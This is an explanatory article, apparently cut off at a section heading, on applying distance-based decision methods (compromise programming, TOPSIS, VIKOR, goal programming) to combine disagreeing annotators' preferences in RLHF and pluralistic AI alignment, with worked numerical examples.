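# Compromise programming, TOPSIS, VIKOR and goal programming as ways to combine conflicting human preferences in AI

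## What does it mean to treat people as criteria?

Compromise programming, TOPSIS, VIKOR and goal programming are methods for choosing among options when none is best in every respect. They come from operations research, the mathematical study of decisions in business, engineering and government. All four measure how far each option is from a reference point. Compromise programming uses the ideal, which is the best available score on each criterion. TOPSIS also considers the distance from the worst scores. VIKOR weighs an option's total shortfall against its largest single shortfall, and goal programming replaces the ideal with chosen targets.

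The arithmetic works just as well when the criteria are people. If several groups disagree about how an AI system should answer a question, an analyst can treat each group's ratings as one criterion and look for the answer closest to what all of them want. The result's authority depends on how closely a person resembles a criterion, and in some respects the resemblance is poor.

### One model and many annotators

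Developers of language models run into this disagreement during training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators read a prompt with two candidate responses and mark the one they prefer. The developer then fits a reward model, which gives each response a single score, so that preferred responses tend to score higher. The usual fit relies on the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that someone prefers one response to another is a logistic function of the difference between their scores. Finally, the developer trains the language model to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point.

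This procedure yields one scale for everybody. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that it treats annotators as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around a common truth. When people really disagree, fitting the reward model aggregates their preferences, and under idealized conditions it ranks responses exactly as the Borda count voting rule does. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) lists among the pipeline's hidden assumptions that aggregation "recovers the true signal".

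In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) measured how often the assumption fails by examining the individual labels in two datasets of human judgments. In MultiPref, four annotators judged each of about 10,000 pairs of responses. They disagreed about which response was better on 39% of the pairs, leaving aside cases where everyone reported a tie or only a slight preference. In HelpSteer2, where three to five annotators rated responses for helpfulness from 1 to 5, the share was 24%. The researchers then read samples of these cases to find the causes, and a single case could have several. Differences over length appeared in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample, while errors in the responses appeared in 14% and 24%. So most of the disagreement came from taste or from prompts that people can reasonably read in two ways. Standard reward models largely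 missed this disagreement. One that the team trained on aggregated HelpSteer2 ratings scored two responses 1.57 points apart where annotators agreed, and still scored them 1.22 points apart where annotators disagreed.

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) describes a method still based on the older view. It estimates one true label for each pair and a reliability score for each annotator, then uses the reliability scores to set how strongly each judgment moves the model. The method improved results on the same two datasets. That is compatible with the findings on taste, since some labels are careless and discounting them helps. But an annotator who consistently likes short answers, in a pool of people who like long ones, can get a low reliability score. Distance methods instead keep each person's or group's scores separate and reconcile them in an explicit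 step.

### The decision matrix

The ordinary use of these methods has one decision maker and several criteria. Marchant, in *From Social Choice to MCDA*, illustrates it with someone who wants to buy a car:

| Car | Price (€) | Top speed (km/h) | Fuel (l/100 km) |
|---|---|---|---|
| c | 17,000 | 170 | 6.0 |
| a | 18,000 | 165 | 6.2 |
| d | 20,500 | 185 | 9.0 |
| b | 21,000 | 185 | 7.5 |

This kind of table is called a decision matrix. Each row is an alternative and each column is a criterion. The ideal point, or utopia point, consists of the best entry from each column, which here means 17,000 euros, 185 km/h and 6.0 litres. No car on the list has all three. The anti-ideal point consists of the worst entries, which are 21,000 euros, 165 km/h and 9.0 litres.

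Car c is cheaper than car a, faster, and uses less fuel, so the buyer can drop a without setting any priorities. An alternative is Pareto optimal when no other is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. Cars b, c and d are all Pareto optimal, so the buyer has to weigh price against speed and fuel use to choose among them.

Regret is the gap between an alternative's score on a criterion and the best score on that criterion. Car d has a regret of 3,500 euros on price, nothing on speed and 3 litres on fuel. Adding 3,500 to 3 would make fuel irrelevant, so analysts usually rescale first. Min-max normalization sets the worst entry in a column to 0 and the best to 1, which gives

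normalized regret = (best score − own score) / (best score − worst score).

When lower numbers are better, as with price, both differences change sign, so the ratio stays the same. Car d's normalized regrets are 0.875, 0 and 1. Each column is then given a weight for how much that criterion matters, and the weights usually add up to 1. A buyer who never drives on motorways would give speed a small weight.

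### From criteria to people

Treating people as criteria is a much older idea than RLHF. Yu (1973), in *A Class of Solutions for Group Decision Problems*, started with the utility functions of a group's members, defined a utopia point for the group, and studied the decisions that minimize "group regret" under a family of distance functions. The formal step is trivial, since, as Bouyssou, Marchant and Perny observe in *Social Choice Theory and Multicriteria Decision Aiding*, one can move between the theory of voting and the theory of multicriteria decisions by swapping a few words, "voter" for "criterion" and "candidate" for "action". They also warn against crude transpositions, and several of their reasons bear on AI.

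The main difference between criteria and people is where the weights come from. A car buyer has overall preferences before any calculation. She may already know that she would take car b over car d, and an analyst can use such judgments to set the weights and check the result. A group has no overall preference to consult, because the purpose of the method is to construct one. The weights then represent each person's share of influence rather than what somebody cares about, and those shares need their own justification. Voting theory usually requires anonymity, meaning that the result must stay the same if two people exchange their preferences. This requirement makes no sense for criteria of unequal importance, but for people it is close to a minimum condition of fairness. Groups of different sizes may still get different weights so that each member counts equally.

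Treating people as criteria also changes who bears the loss. A buyer who accepts a slower car to save money gives up the speed and keeps the money herself, so she can decide whether the trade is worth it. If a developer picks a response that delights two groups and offends a third, the third group gets nothing in exchange. Its low score is a complaint from people who may never have agreed to the trade.

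People can also change their minds and misreport what they think. The philosopher Susan Hurley used the first fact to argue that Arrow's theorem does not carry over to moral reasoning. The theorem, due to the economist Kenneth Arrow, shows that no rule for combining rankings of three or more options meets all of a short list of modest conditions, one of which is that the rule must handle every possible set of rankings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* recounts Hurley's argument that this condition is inappropriate for moral criteria, because a criterion can rank given alternatives in only one way. The condition does apply to annotators, since a developer cannot know beforehand what they will prefer.

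Bouyssou and his co-authors note that an election normally has a fixed list of candidates, while the options in a multicriteria problem keep changing as the analysis proceeds. AI is closer to the multicriteria problem in this respect, because a language model can always produce another response. It therefore matters a lot how a method behaves when someone adds or removes a response.

### Are the scores comparable?

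Euros and litres also differ in kind, but the buyer can set an exchange rate by saying how many euros a litre is worth to her. Nobody can set such a rate between two people. Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, quote a 1957 remark by R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa that there seems to be no "outside thing" that both persons can measure to find the relation between their units. Caradonna and Raines propose to call utilities comparable exactly when they share a common unit of measurement, which generalizes pricing everything in terms of one good. Ratings of chatbot responses have no obvious common unit, since one annotator may give a 6 grudgingly and another may give it enthusiastically.

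Regret removes part of the problem. It is a difference on one person's own scale, so it doesn't change if one group habitually scores everything two points higher than another. But a problem remains if a point means more to one group than to another, because any method that adds or compares regrets weighs one group's points against another's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* distinguishes such unit comparisons from level comparisons, which concern whether one person is better off than another. Methods built on regret need only unit comparisons. The economist Amartya Sen proved that numerical utilities cannot escape Arrow's result without some comparison between people.

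Min-max normalization sets a common unit by stipulating that the distance from each person's worst option to their best is 1. The encyclopedia's entry raises an old objection to treating people's extremes as equal: it is doubtful that fairness requires us to equate a modest person content with cheap food and someone satisfied only by caviar. Similarly, a group that hardly minds which AI response it gets will count as much as a group that finds one of the responses insulting. The effect of this scaling on the outcome varies from case to case.

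### What the columns can contain

The simplest way to do this in AI is to fill the matrix with people's scores for particular responses, with a column for each person or group. HelpSteer2's ratings could be used almost unchanged. Most preference data could not, because it records which response someone preferred but not by how much. Using columns for groups involves a further decision, since a group's score is already an average over its members. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) illustrates what averages can hide with a hypothetical case in which two groups of equal size choose an option 80% and 20% of the time. A model that swaps the two groups' rates still matches the overall figure of 50%.

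A developer can instead train a separate reward model for each person or group and combine their outputs. This gets around the lack of ratings, because each model turns comparisons into scores. But a Bradley-Terry fit turns consistent choices into large score differences, so the scores don't show whether an annotator has strong feelings or is merely careful. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) sets out the simplest way to combine such models, a weighted sum of individual utilities, and defends it with John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem. Under that theorem, if a social preference over uncertain prospects obeys the axioms of expected utility, and is indifferent whenever every individual is indifferent, then it must rank prospects by a weighted sum of individual utilities.

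Harsanyi's theorem is a serious argument against any distance that penalizes large regrets more than in proportion to their size, because no weighted sum of utilities does that. Anyone who wants such a distance has to reject one of his premises, most likely the premise that a society should treat gambles as a rational individual would, since it rules out caring about how evenly a given total of satisfaction is spread. The theorem also doesn't determine the weights, so the developer still has to decide how much influence each person should have.

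Stated values are a third possible input, and using them doesn't require anyone to score responses. *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (2026) uses the European Values Study of 2017, which covered 36 countries. Respondents who answered 1 or 2 on one survey item count as religious and represent the value "religiosity", while those who answered 3 or 4 represent "permissiveness". This gives each country a value system, which consists of judgments about how actions bear on the two values and a weight for each value. The task is to combine the countries' systems. The labels are crude, and many religious people would dispute that they lack permissiveness. Values can guide a system in situations where no one has rated any response, but getting from an agreed value to an actual answer takes an extra step of interpretation.

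A distance method usually selects one alternative, whatever the columns contain. This is only part of what people mean by pluralistic alignment, the attempt to align AI with people whose values differ. Wu and Bodhwani distinguish optimizing for one broadly acceptable response from representing the range of preferences in a population. A system could instead present several views, follow whichever perspective a user asks for, or reproduce how often people give each answer. Distance methods are most relevant where the system must choose a single behaviour, such as a default tone or a rule about when to refuse.

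### Three groups and three responses

A small example shows most of the differences between the methods. Three groups of equal size score three responses, with higher numbers better. The user's prompt, "I'm struggling with a loss," comes from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025). Response A might offer secular comfort, response C might appeal to the user's faith, and response B might do a little of each.

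| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Response B | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Response C | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| Ideal point | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| Anti-ideal point | 2 | 3 | 1 |

Groups 1 and 2 rank the responses A, B, C, and group 3 ranks them in reverse. All three responses are Pareto optimal, since any switch from one to another makes some group worse off. A fourth response with scores of (5, 5, 5) would not be Pareto optimal, because every group prefers B to it. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) cites a 2024 result that a reward model restricted to a linear form can reverse a unanimous preference like this one, even if it is optimally trained.

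The raw regrets are (0, 0, 9) for A, (4, 3, 4) for B and (8, 6, 0) for C. Dividing each by the distance between best and worst in its column, which is 8 for group 1, 6 for group 2 and 9 for group 3, gives the normalized regrets:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Response B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.444 |
| Response C | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Even here, the choice of unit changes which group loses more from response B. In raw points, group 3 loses 4 and group 2 loses 3. After normalization, group 2 loses more (0.5 against 0.444) because it used a narrower range of the scale. The groups are equal in size, so each gets a weight of one third.

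The ideal point (10, 9, 10) depends on which responses are on offer. If group 3 had seen only A and B, its best available score would have been 6, and its regret for B would have been zero. This is a practical concern for language models. Zhang, Milli and their co-authors surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and gave the same everyday prompts to 21 language models. People within each country differed widely in the values they liked to see in a response. The models' English responses clustered around secular values and self-expression, and matched only 41% of the human preferences. In 60 to 80% of cases, a set of four sampled responses contained none that expressed traditional values, or none that put economic and physical security first. As a remedy, they tried asking one model for four responses "that represent diverse values" in a single prompt,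 which raised the share of sets with at least one traditional response from 15% to 60%.

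## How does compromise programming find the option nearest the ideal?

Compromise programming computes each option's distance from the ideal point and picks the closest one. The method dates from 1973, when Yu published a paper on group decisions and Milan Zeleny published a chapter called *Compromise Programming*. *An Axiomatization of the Euclidean Compromise Solution*, by Voorneveld and van den Nouweland, quotes Zeleny's view that getting as close as possible to a perceived ideal is "the rationale of human choice". This is doubtful as psychology, since many people settle for the first option that is good enough, but the method doesn't depend on it.

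### From regrets to a single distance

The calculation starts from the normalized regrets, which run from 0 for a group's best response to 1 for its worst. The analyst multiplies each regret by the group's weight, raises the result to a power p, adds up these terms and takes the p-th root:

distance = [(w₁r₁)^p + (w₂r₂)^p + … + (wₙrₙ)^p]^(1/p)

Here r₁ is the first group's regret, w₁ is its weight, and p can be any number from 1 upwards. The distance is the sum of the weighted regrets when p = 1 and the ordinary straight-line distance when p = 2. Yu and Leitmann (1974), in *Compromise Solutions, Domination Structures, and Salukvadze's Solution*, pointed out that Salukvadze had separately proposed the p = 2 version for problems in control theory. As p grows, the largest term increasingly determines the distance, and at p = infinity the distance is the largest weighted regret.

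The table below compares the three responses to the grieving user. It leaves out the groups' weights because they are equal and would only multiply every distance by the same number.

| | p = 1 | p = 2 | p = infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Response B | 1.444 | 0.835 | 0.5 |
| Response C | 2 | 1.414 | 1 |

Response A gives group 3 a regret of 1 and the other groups none, so its distance is 1 whatever p is. Response B's regrets are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.444, so its distance is 1.444 with p = 1. Squaring shrinks the regrets to 0.25, 0.25 and 0.198, so with p = 2 the distance is the square root of their sum, 0.835. A is therefore nearer the ideal with p = 1, while B is nearer with p = 2 and p = infinity. The order switches at a p of about 1.5, but other scores would move that point or remove it.

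### Total welfare and the worst-off

When p = 1, the option with the least total regret is also the one with the highest total score. An option's total regret is the sum of the best scores minus the sum of its own scores, and the best scores are the same for every option. The ideal point therefore affects the choice only through normalization, which uses it to set each group's unit. This makes p = 1 a weighted sum of the kind that Harsanyi's theorem supports, which is why writers call it utilitarian, or Benthamite after Jeremy Bentham. In the example, moving from A to B would reduce group 3's regret by 0.556 but increase the other two groups' combined regret by 1, so A is still the choice under p = 1.

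Yu and Leitmann also connect p = 1 with simple majority rule. If there are only two responses, normalization gives each person a regret of 0 or 1, and the total is the number of people who don't get their favourite. Since 0 and 1 don't change when raised to a power, every finite p then selects the majority's favourite if everyone has the same weight. The choice of a finite p matters only when some regrets fall between 0 and 1.

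At p = infinity the method minimizes the largest regret. *Bentham, Marx and Rawls ethical principles* (González-Pachón and Romero, 2016) links this to the philosopher John Rawls, who thought that a society should be judged by how its worst-off members fare. The link is loose, because the group with the largest regret need not be the worst off. Suppose one group gives the chosen response a 3 and no available response a higher score, while another group gives it a 6 but would give a different response a 10. The first group has no regret, so the method prioritizes reducing the second group's regret. Rawls's principle requires comparing how well off people are, and regret was attractive partly because it avoids such comparisons.

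A better defence of p = infinity applies when the weights are unknown. Suppose a developer accepts weighted sums but has no idea what the right weights are. Any response she picks might fall short of the best response under the true weights. The shortfall is always largest when all the weight is on one group, and it then equals that group's regret. To guard against the worst case, she therefore picks the response whose largest regret is smallest. Weng (2017), in *From Preference-Based to Multiobjective Sequential Decision-Making*, uses this reasoning to justify p = infinity when nobody knows the reward values. The rule is very cautious, and a developer who knows something about the weights has less reason to follow it.

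### Is p a dial?

Yu and Leitmann report that, for two people whose attainable scores form a suitably convex set, raising p lowers both the sum of the utilities and the larger of the two regrets. Raising p therefore gives up some total welfare in exchange for a smaller worst regret. But Freimer and Yu (1976) constructed an example in *Some New Results on Compromise Solutions for Group Decision Problems* to show that such results are almost impossible to get for more than two people.

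Raising p from 1 to 2 can increase both the total regret and the largest regret. For example, three people might have regrets of 9, 9 and 0 under option A, and 10, 5 and 4 under option B. Option A has the lower total, 18 against 19, so it wins with p = 1. It also has the lower maximum, 9 against 10, so it wins with p = infinity. With p = 2, however, option B wins because its distance from the ideal is 11.9, against 12.7 for option A. Using p = 2 may still be a good choice here, since option B leaves one person with a heavy loss instead of two, but that is a different reason from reducing the largest regret, which raising p might be expected to do.

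Yu and Leitmann's more general reservation was that choosing p and the weights fixes how much each group's loss counts relative to every other group's, when people often have only partial knowledge of this. Someone might be sure only that group 3's regret should count at least as much as each other group's and at most twice as much. With p = 1, response A wins if group 3's weight is less than 1.8 times each other group's, B wins between 1.8 and 2.25 times, and C wins above 2.25 times. That person can rule out C but can't yet choose between A and B. Compromise programming would still select one response, and Yu and Leitmann warn that the decision maker may not actually want it.

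### A flaw at p = infinity

For every finite p, a compromise solution is Pareto optimal if all the weights are positive, because any change that helps one group and harms nobody shortens the distance to the ideal. This guarantee fails at p = infinity, where only the largest regret counts.

Suppose the developer adds a response with scores of 6, 7 and 6 from the three groups. It is as good as B for groups 1 and 3 and better for group 2. Its regrets are 0.5, 0.333 and 0.444. Its largest regret equals B's, so the two tie and the method may return B. The method guarantees only weak Pareto optimality, meaning that no other option is better for every group.

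The usual fix adds a small multiple of the total regret to the largest regret. With a multiple of 0.01, B's distance becomes 0.514 and the new response's becomes 0.513, so the new response correctly ranks ahead of B. The multiple has to stay small, because otherwise the total regret can determine the ranking. Among the original three responses, A would rank ahead of B if the multiple exceeded 1.125.

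### Options that weighted sums cannot reach

Response B can win with p = 1 if group 3 gets just under half of the total weight. If B had been slightly worse, scoring 5 with every group, its regrets would be 0.625, 0.667 and 0.556. It would still be Pareto optimal next to A and C, but no weights would make it win a weighted sum. When the weights add up to 1, A's total regret equals group 3's weight and C's equals the combined weight of the other two groups, so at least one of them is always 0.5 or less, while B's is never below 0.556. With p = infinity and equal weights, B would win because its largest regret is 0.667, compared with 1 for both A and C.

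A max-type distance, often called a Tchebycheff or Chebyshev distance, can find Pareto-optimal options that a weighted sum misses. The Pareto-optimal options form a frontier in the space of scores, and a weighted sum moves a flat surface towards that frontier until it touches. If the frontier has a dent, the surface rests on the edges and never reaches the bottom. The level sets of a max-type distance have corners, and a corner fits into the dent. *Harmony Harness* (2026), which uses such a distance to improve the software around AI agents, gives this as a reason for preferring it to a weighted sum. The advantage hardly came up in its own tests, since the frontier on one benchmark had only two points early on and ended with a single version that was best on both objectives. *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026), a study of structural design, describes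 a related method that can reach every Pareto-optimal point with suitable settings, although any one setting guarantees only a weakly Pareto-optimal result.

Dents matter less when a system can randomize. A model that gives response A half the time and response C half the time has expected scores of 6, 6 and 5.5, which beats a fixed response that scores 5 with everyone. A randomized policy's expected score is the average of its responses' scores, weighted by how often each response occurs. For a fixed set of responses, allowing every mixture fills in the dents and makes the set of expected scores convex. Language models usually sample their responses, so they are already randomized policies. *Multi-objective Markov Decision Process* (2026) allows randomized policies throughout because deterministic ones can miss Pareto-optimal results.

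Even on a convex frontier, a weighted sum can fail to pick a single option. At the weights where A and C tie, every mixture of the two also ties. RLHF's penalty for drifting from the starting model removes this problem by rounding off the flat stretches of the frontier. *SURF* (Jiang, Huang and Chen, 2026) shows that in reinforcement learning with two rewards and such a penalty, each choice of weights has a single best policy, and every Pareto-optimal policy is best for some weights. The weights are still hard to use as a control, because Jiang and colleagues found that evenly spaced weights rarely give evenly spaced results. A small change in the weights can move the policy a long way in one region and hardly at all in another.

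Max-type distances are useful in training a language model mainly because they can select an even compromise without anyone searching for the weights that produce it. Their ability to reach hidden points is a weaker reason to use them here. However, they need an ideal point. *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a benchmark for reinforcement learning with several objectives, notes that this point is not readily available during training and uses a moving estimate instead.

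With randomization, the result also depends on whether the developer measures the distance before or after averaging. A coin flip between A and C gives each group an expected regret of 0.5, so at p = infinity its distance is 0.5, the same as B's. But if the developer measures the distance of each response first and then averages, the coin flip scores 1, because A and C each leave some group with a regret of 1. Response B scores 0.5 either way. Weng notes that the order makes no difference for weighted sums but generally does for non-linear functions. He considers it normal to apply the distance to expected totals, but adds that expectations may be a poor guide when someone faces a decision only a few times. A grieving user may ask only once, and an even average across conversations does little to help someone who gets the wrong response. This is a reason to measure each response first, at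 least where a single bad answer does real harm.

### Distance between people's positions

The same formula can also be used without a table of scores. Each person states a position, and the analyst looks for the position closest to all of them. If one person's position is 100 and the result is 150, the gap is 50. The formula uses this gap as the person's regret, since each person's ideal is to get exactly what they asked for.

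Take five annotators who want replies of 50, 100, 100, 150 and 600 words. The best length depends on p:

| | Chosen length | Sum of gaps | Sum of squared gaps | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 1 (median) | 100 | 600 | 255,000 | 500 |
| p = 2 (mean) | 200 | 800 | 205,000 | 400 |
| p = infinity (midpoint of the extremes) | 325 | 1,175 | 283,125 | 275 |

The median minimizes the sum because adding a word to the reply brings it one word closer to everyone who wants more and takes it one word further from everyone else. Lengthening the reply therefore reduces the sum until as many people want a shorter reply as want a longer one. With p = 2, the sizes of the gaps also matter, and the best length is the mean. With p = infinity, only the shortest and longest requests matter, and the best length is halfway between them. If the fifth annotator asked for 1,600 words instead of 600, the median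 would stay at 100, but the mean would rise to 400 and the midpoint to 825. Dopazo and González-Pachón, who used these distances to estimate weights from pairwise comparisons, likewise describe p = 1 as more robust to extreme values and p = infinity as more sensitive to them.

Writers also call p = 1 "utilitarian" here, but the label is accurate only if each person's annoyance grows in proportion to the gap between what they wanted and what they got. When people score responses, the scores are already supposed to measure satisfaction, whereas a gap of 400 words measures only length. *Approximately Optimal Mechanisms for Strategyproof Facility Location* (Feigenbaum, Sethuraman and Ye, 2013) studies where to place a facility that people have to travel to, and it states openly the assumption that each person's burden equals their distance from the facility. If annoyance instead grows with the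 square of the gap, the mean length, 200 words, produces the least total annoyance, and a utilitarian should choose p = 2. If people care only whether they get exactly what they asked for, the utilitarian answer is the most common request. The exponent therefore mixes a fact about how people experience a gap with a moral view about how gaps should be distributed.

The egalitarian reading is more reliable. If everyone's annoyance grows with the gap in the same way, the person with the largest gap is also the most annoyed, whatever the shape of the curve, so p = infinity gives the same answer in every case. This reading still fails if some people care much more about length than others do.

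When two people disagree and p = 1, every point between their preferred points has the same total gap, so giving one person everything is as good as meeting in the middle. Feigenbaum and colleagues point out that any p above 1 selects the exact midpoint.

### Consensus over many judgments

Jacinto González-Pachón and Carlos Romero developed this second use into a general method. Earlier writers had looked for the ranking that disagreed least, in total, with the rankings of several committees. Their *Distance-based consensus methods* (1999) recast that problem as goal programming, with one model that minimizes total disagreement, another that minimizes the largest disagreement, and an extended model that includes both as special cases. Their *Aggregation of ordinal and cardinal preferences* (2008) broadened the approach to cover preferences that come with a strength as well as plain rankings.

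In the general version, each person fills in a table comparing every pair of objects, and the consensus is the table with the smallest total p-norm distance from the individual tables. Their 2016 paper adds a principle named after Karl Marx, which requires everyone to have the same weighted gap from the consensus. This requirement usually can't be met. On a single scale, no point is equally far from three different positions, so the method makes the gaps as equal as possible.

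When the weights stand for groups of different sizes, the answer can depend on whether each gap is multiplied by its weight before or after being raised to the power p. Suppose 90% of people want replies of 100 words and 10% want 600. *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment* (Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues, 2022) uses this distance to combine value systems, and applies the weight after the power. The paper proves that p = 2 then gives the weighted mean, which is 150 words here. At p = infinity the weights have no effect, and the answer is 350 words however small the minority is. The formula at the start of this section applies the weight before the power, which gives about 106 words for p = 2 and 150 for p = infinity.

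Keeping the weight outside the power gives the same result as counting every person separately, so it is the natural choice when weights stand for numbers of people. With the weight inside, p = 2 squares the shares, so a minority one-ninth the size of the majority counts for only one eighty-first as much. A developer who picks a high p to protect small groups could therefore lose much of that protection by putting the weight inside.

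Salas-Molina, Bistaffa and Rodríguez-Aguilar (2024), in *A General Approach for Computing a Consensus in Group Decision Making*, found a way to compute the consensus for any p and for combinations of several. They tested it on a forest plan for Lycksele in Sweden, for which seven people who used the forest for recreation had compared the importance of five criteria in pairs. The gaps between their answers and the consensus were:

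| Consensus | Mean gap | Variance of gaps | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 1 | 1.05 | 2.47 | 6 |
| p = 2 | 1.20 | 1.45 | 4.57 |
| p = infinity | 3.03 | 1.75 | 4 |
| p = 1 and p = infinity, rescaled | 1.13 | 1.92 | 4 |

The mean gap is very high for p = infinity. In at least one comparison, the answers are so far apart that a gap of 4 is unavoidable, so the consensus values for all the others can fall anywhere within 4 of everybody's answer without increasing the largest gap. This is the flaw of weak Pareto optimality on a larger scale.

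Adding the two distances together gave the same result as p = 1, because the total gap of about 184 far outweighed the largest gap of 4. Salas-Molina and colleagues then divided each distance by the lowest value it could reach on its own before adding them. This kept the largest gap at 4 and lowered the mean gap to 1.13, close to the minimum of 1.05. Only seven people gave answers, but the comparison gives a developer who wants to protect the worst-off good reason not to use p = infinity alone.

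## How do TOPSIS and VIKOR rank options, and why do they disagree?

In the Swedish forest plan, the best consensus came from combining two distances, the total gap and the largest gap. VIKOR uses the same combination to rank a list of options. TOPSIS keeps the straight-line distance (p = 2) and adds the anti-ideal as a second reference point. Both methods favor options close to the ideal, but for the grieving user TOPSIS ranks response A first and VIKOR ranks response B first.

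### The TOPSIS algorithm

Ching-Lai Hwang and Kwangsun Yoon published TOPSIS, the Technique for Order Preference by Similarity to Ideal Solution, in 1981. *A state-of the-art survey of TOPSIS applications* (Behzadian, Khanmohammadi Otaghsara and colleagues, 2012) reviewed 266 papers on it, about half of them on supply chains or on engineering and manufacturing. According to the survey, TOPSIS needs numeric scores in commensurable units, and higher scores must be either always better or always worse. Ratings from different people don't clearly have commensurable units, so the normalization has to supply a common one.

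For J options, the steps are:

1. Divide each score x by the length of its column: x / √(x₁² + x₂² + … + x_J²). This is vector normalization.
2. Multiply each result by the weight of the group in that column.
3. Take the best entry in each column as the ideal point and the worst as the anti-ideal point.
4. Compute each option's straight-line distance from the ideal, D⁺, and from the anti-ideal, D⁻.
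5. Compute closeness = D⁻ / (D⁺ + D⁻), which is 1 at the ideal and 0 at the anti-ideal.
6. Rank the options by closeness, highest first.

Group 1 gave the three responses 10, 6 and 2. The length of that column is √140, or 11.83, so the scores become 0.845, 0.507 and 0.169. Equal weights would shrink both distances by the same factor and cancel out of the closeness, so the table leaves them out:

| | D⁺ | D⁻ | Closeness |
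|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 0.769 | 0.862 | 0.529 |
| Response B | 0.550 | 0.607 | 0.525 |
| Response C | 0.862 | 0.769 | 0.471 |

A wins narrowly, although B is much nearer the ideal.

Opricovic and Tzeng (2004), in *Compromise solution by MCDM methods*, criticize TOPSIS for allowing this. They quote a textbook's claim that the option nearest the ideal is guaranteed to be farthest from the anti-ideal, and show that it is false. An option that is farther from the ideal can still win if it is farther from the anti-ideal by a larger percentage. Here A is 40% farther than B from the ideal and 42% farther from the anti-ideal, so A wins.

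They also object that TOPSIS has no setting for how much each distance matters. Multiplying the two distances by weights wouldn't help, because the ranking depends only on the ratio of D⁻ to D⁺. Doubling every D⁺, for example, halves every ratio without changing their order. Kuo (2017), in *A modified TOPSIS with a different ranking index*, calls this a flaw and proposes another index.

### Does distance from the worst protect anyone?

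One could object to Opricovic and Tzeng that avoiding the worst outcome is a different goal from approaching the best one. For example, a developer might reasonably care more about not hurting a grieving user than about finding the perfect words. Opricovic and Tzeng accept that staying far from the anti-ideal can be a goal, but only "in a particular situation".

D⁻ doesn't measure whether any group gets its worst outcome. B is the only response that gives no group its lowest score, yet it has the smallest D⁻ of the three. Even C, which gives groups 1 and 2 their lowest scores, is farther from the anti-ideal. This happens because straight-line distance squares each group's gain over its lowest score, so one very large gain can outweigh several moderate ones.

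Susmaga, Szczęch and Brzezinski (2023), in *Towards Explainable TOPSIS*, proved a formula that makes this easier to see. After min-max normalization, let m be an option's mean score across the groups and s the standard deviation of its scores, a measure of how unequally it treats them. With equal weights, and after dividing the distances by the square root of the number of groups,

D⁺ = √((1 − m)² + s²) and D⁻ = √(m² + s²).

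Inequality between groups therefore increases both distances. In *Utility Inspired Generalizations of TOPSIS*, Szczęch and Susmaga (2025) show that inequality lowers an option's closeness when its mean is above one half, raises it when the mean is below one half, and has no effect when the mean is exactly one half.

This is hard to defend when each column represents a group of people. A response that gives every group a normalized score of 0.4 has a closeness of 0.4. Response C gives two groups 0 and the third group 1, and its closeness is 0.414, so TOPSIS ranks it higher. Yet C has a lower total and leaves two groups worse off, so neither a utilitarian nor someone concerned with the worst-off would prefer it. With four groups, a response that gives two of them their best and two their worst ties with one that leaves everybody halfway between. *The Behavioral TOPSIS Based on Prospect Theory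 and Regret Theory* (Liu, Yang and Jiang, 2023) likewise objects that the classical method cannot separate options when their distances to the ideal and anti-ideal are the same, and proposes a version that accounts for people's aversion to losses and regret.

Response A's win is less strange, because its normalized scores of 1, 1 and 0 have a mean of 0.667, while B's mean is 0.519. A's uneven scores count against it, but its higher mean outweighs that. A developer who finds this persuasive could get the same answer more transparently from compromise programming with p = 1. One who wants to avoid giving any group its worst response should instead look at the largest regret, as VIKOR does.

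Szczęch and Susmaga propose a fix that lets the decision maker adjust how much the mean and the spread affect the ranking. If the spread has no influence, the method ranks options by their weighted mean, as an ordinary weighted sum does. For groups of people, making that adjustment would mean choosing how much inequality matters, a choice that is implicit in standard TOPSIS.

### The VIKOR algorithm

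Serafim Opricović, a civil engineer in Belgrade, developed the basic ideas of VIKOR in his 1979 doctoral dissertation. The name abbreviates the Serbian for "multicriteria optimization and compromise solution". The method starts from the same normalized regrets as compromise programming:

1. Find the best and worst score in each column, and compute every option's normalized regrets r₁, r₂, …, rₙ for the n groups.
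2. Add up the weighted regrets: S = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ.
3. Find the largest weighted regret: R = max(w₁r₁, w₂r₂, …, wₙrₙ).
4. Rescale S and R by their ranges across the options, and combine them with a weight v between 0 and 1:

   Q = v × (S − S_min) / (S_max − S_min) + (1 − v) × (R − R_min) / (R_max − R_min).

5. Rank the options by Q, lowest first.
6. Check two conditions. "Acceptable advantage" requires the runner-up's Q to exceed the leader's by at least 1/(J − 1), where J is the number of options. "Acceptable stability" requires the leader to have the lowest S or the lowest R as well.
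7. If both conditions hold, return the leader alone. If only stability fails, return the top two. If advantage fails, return every option whose Q is less than 1/(J − 1) above the leader's.

With a weight of one third for each group and v = 0.5, the results are:

| | S | R | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.500 |
| Response B | 0.481 | 0.167 | 0.222 |
| Response C | 0.667 | 0.333 | 1.000 |

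B leads and has the lowest R, so it meets the stability condition. But it is only 0.278 ahead of A, and with three options it needs a lead of 0.5. VIKOR therefore returns both B and A. It leaves out C, which trails B by 0.778.

### Group loss, individual loss and v

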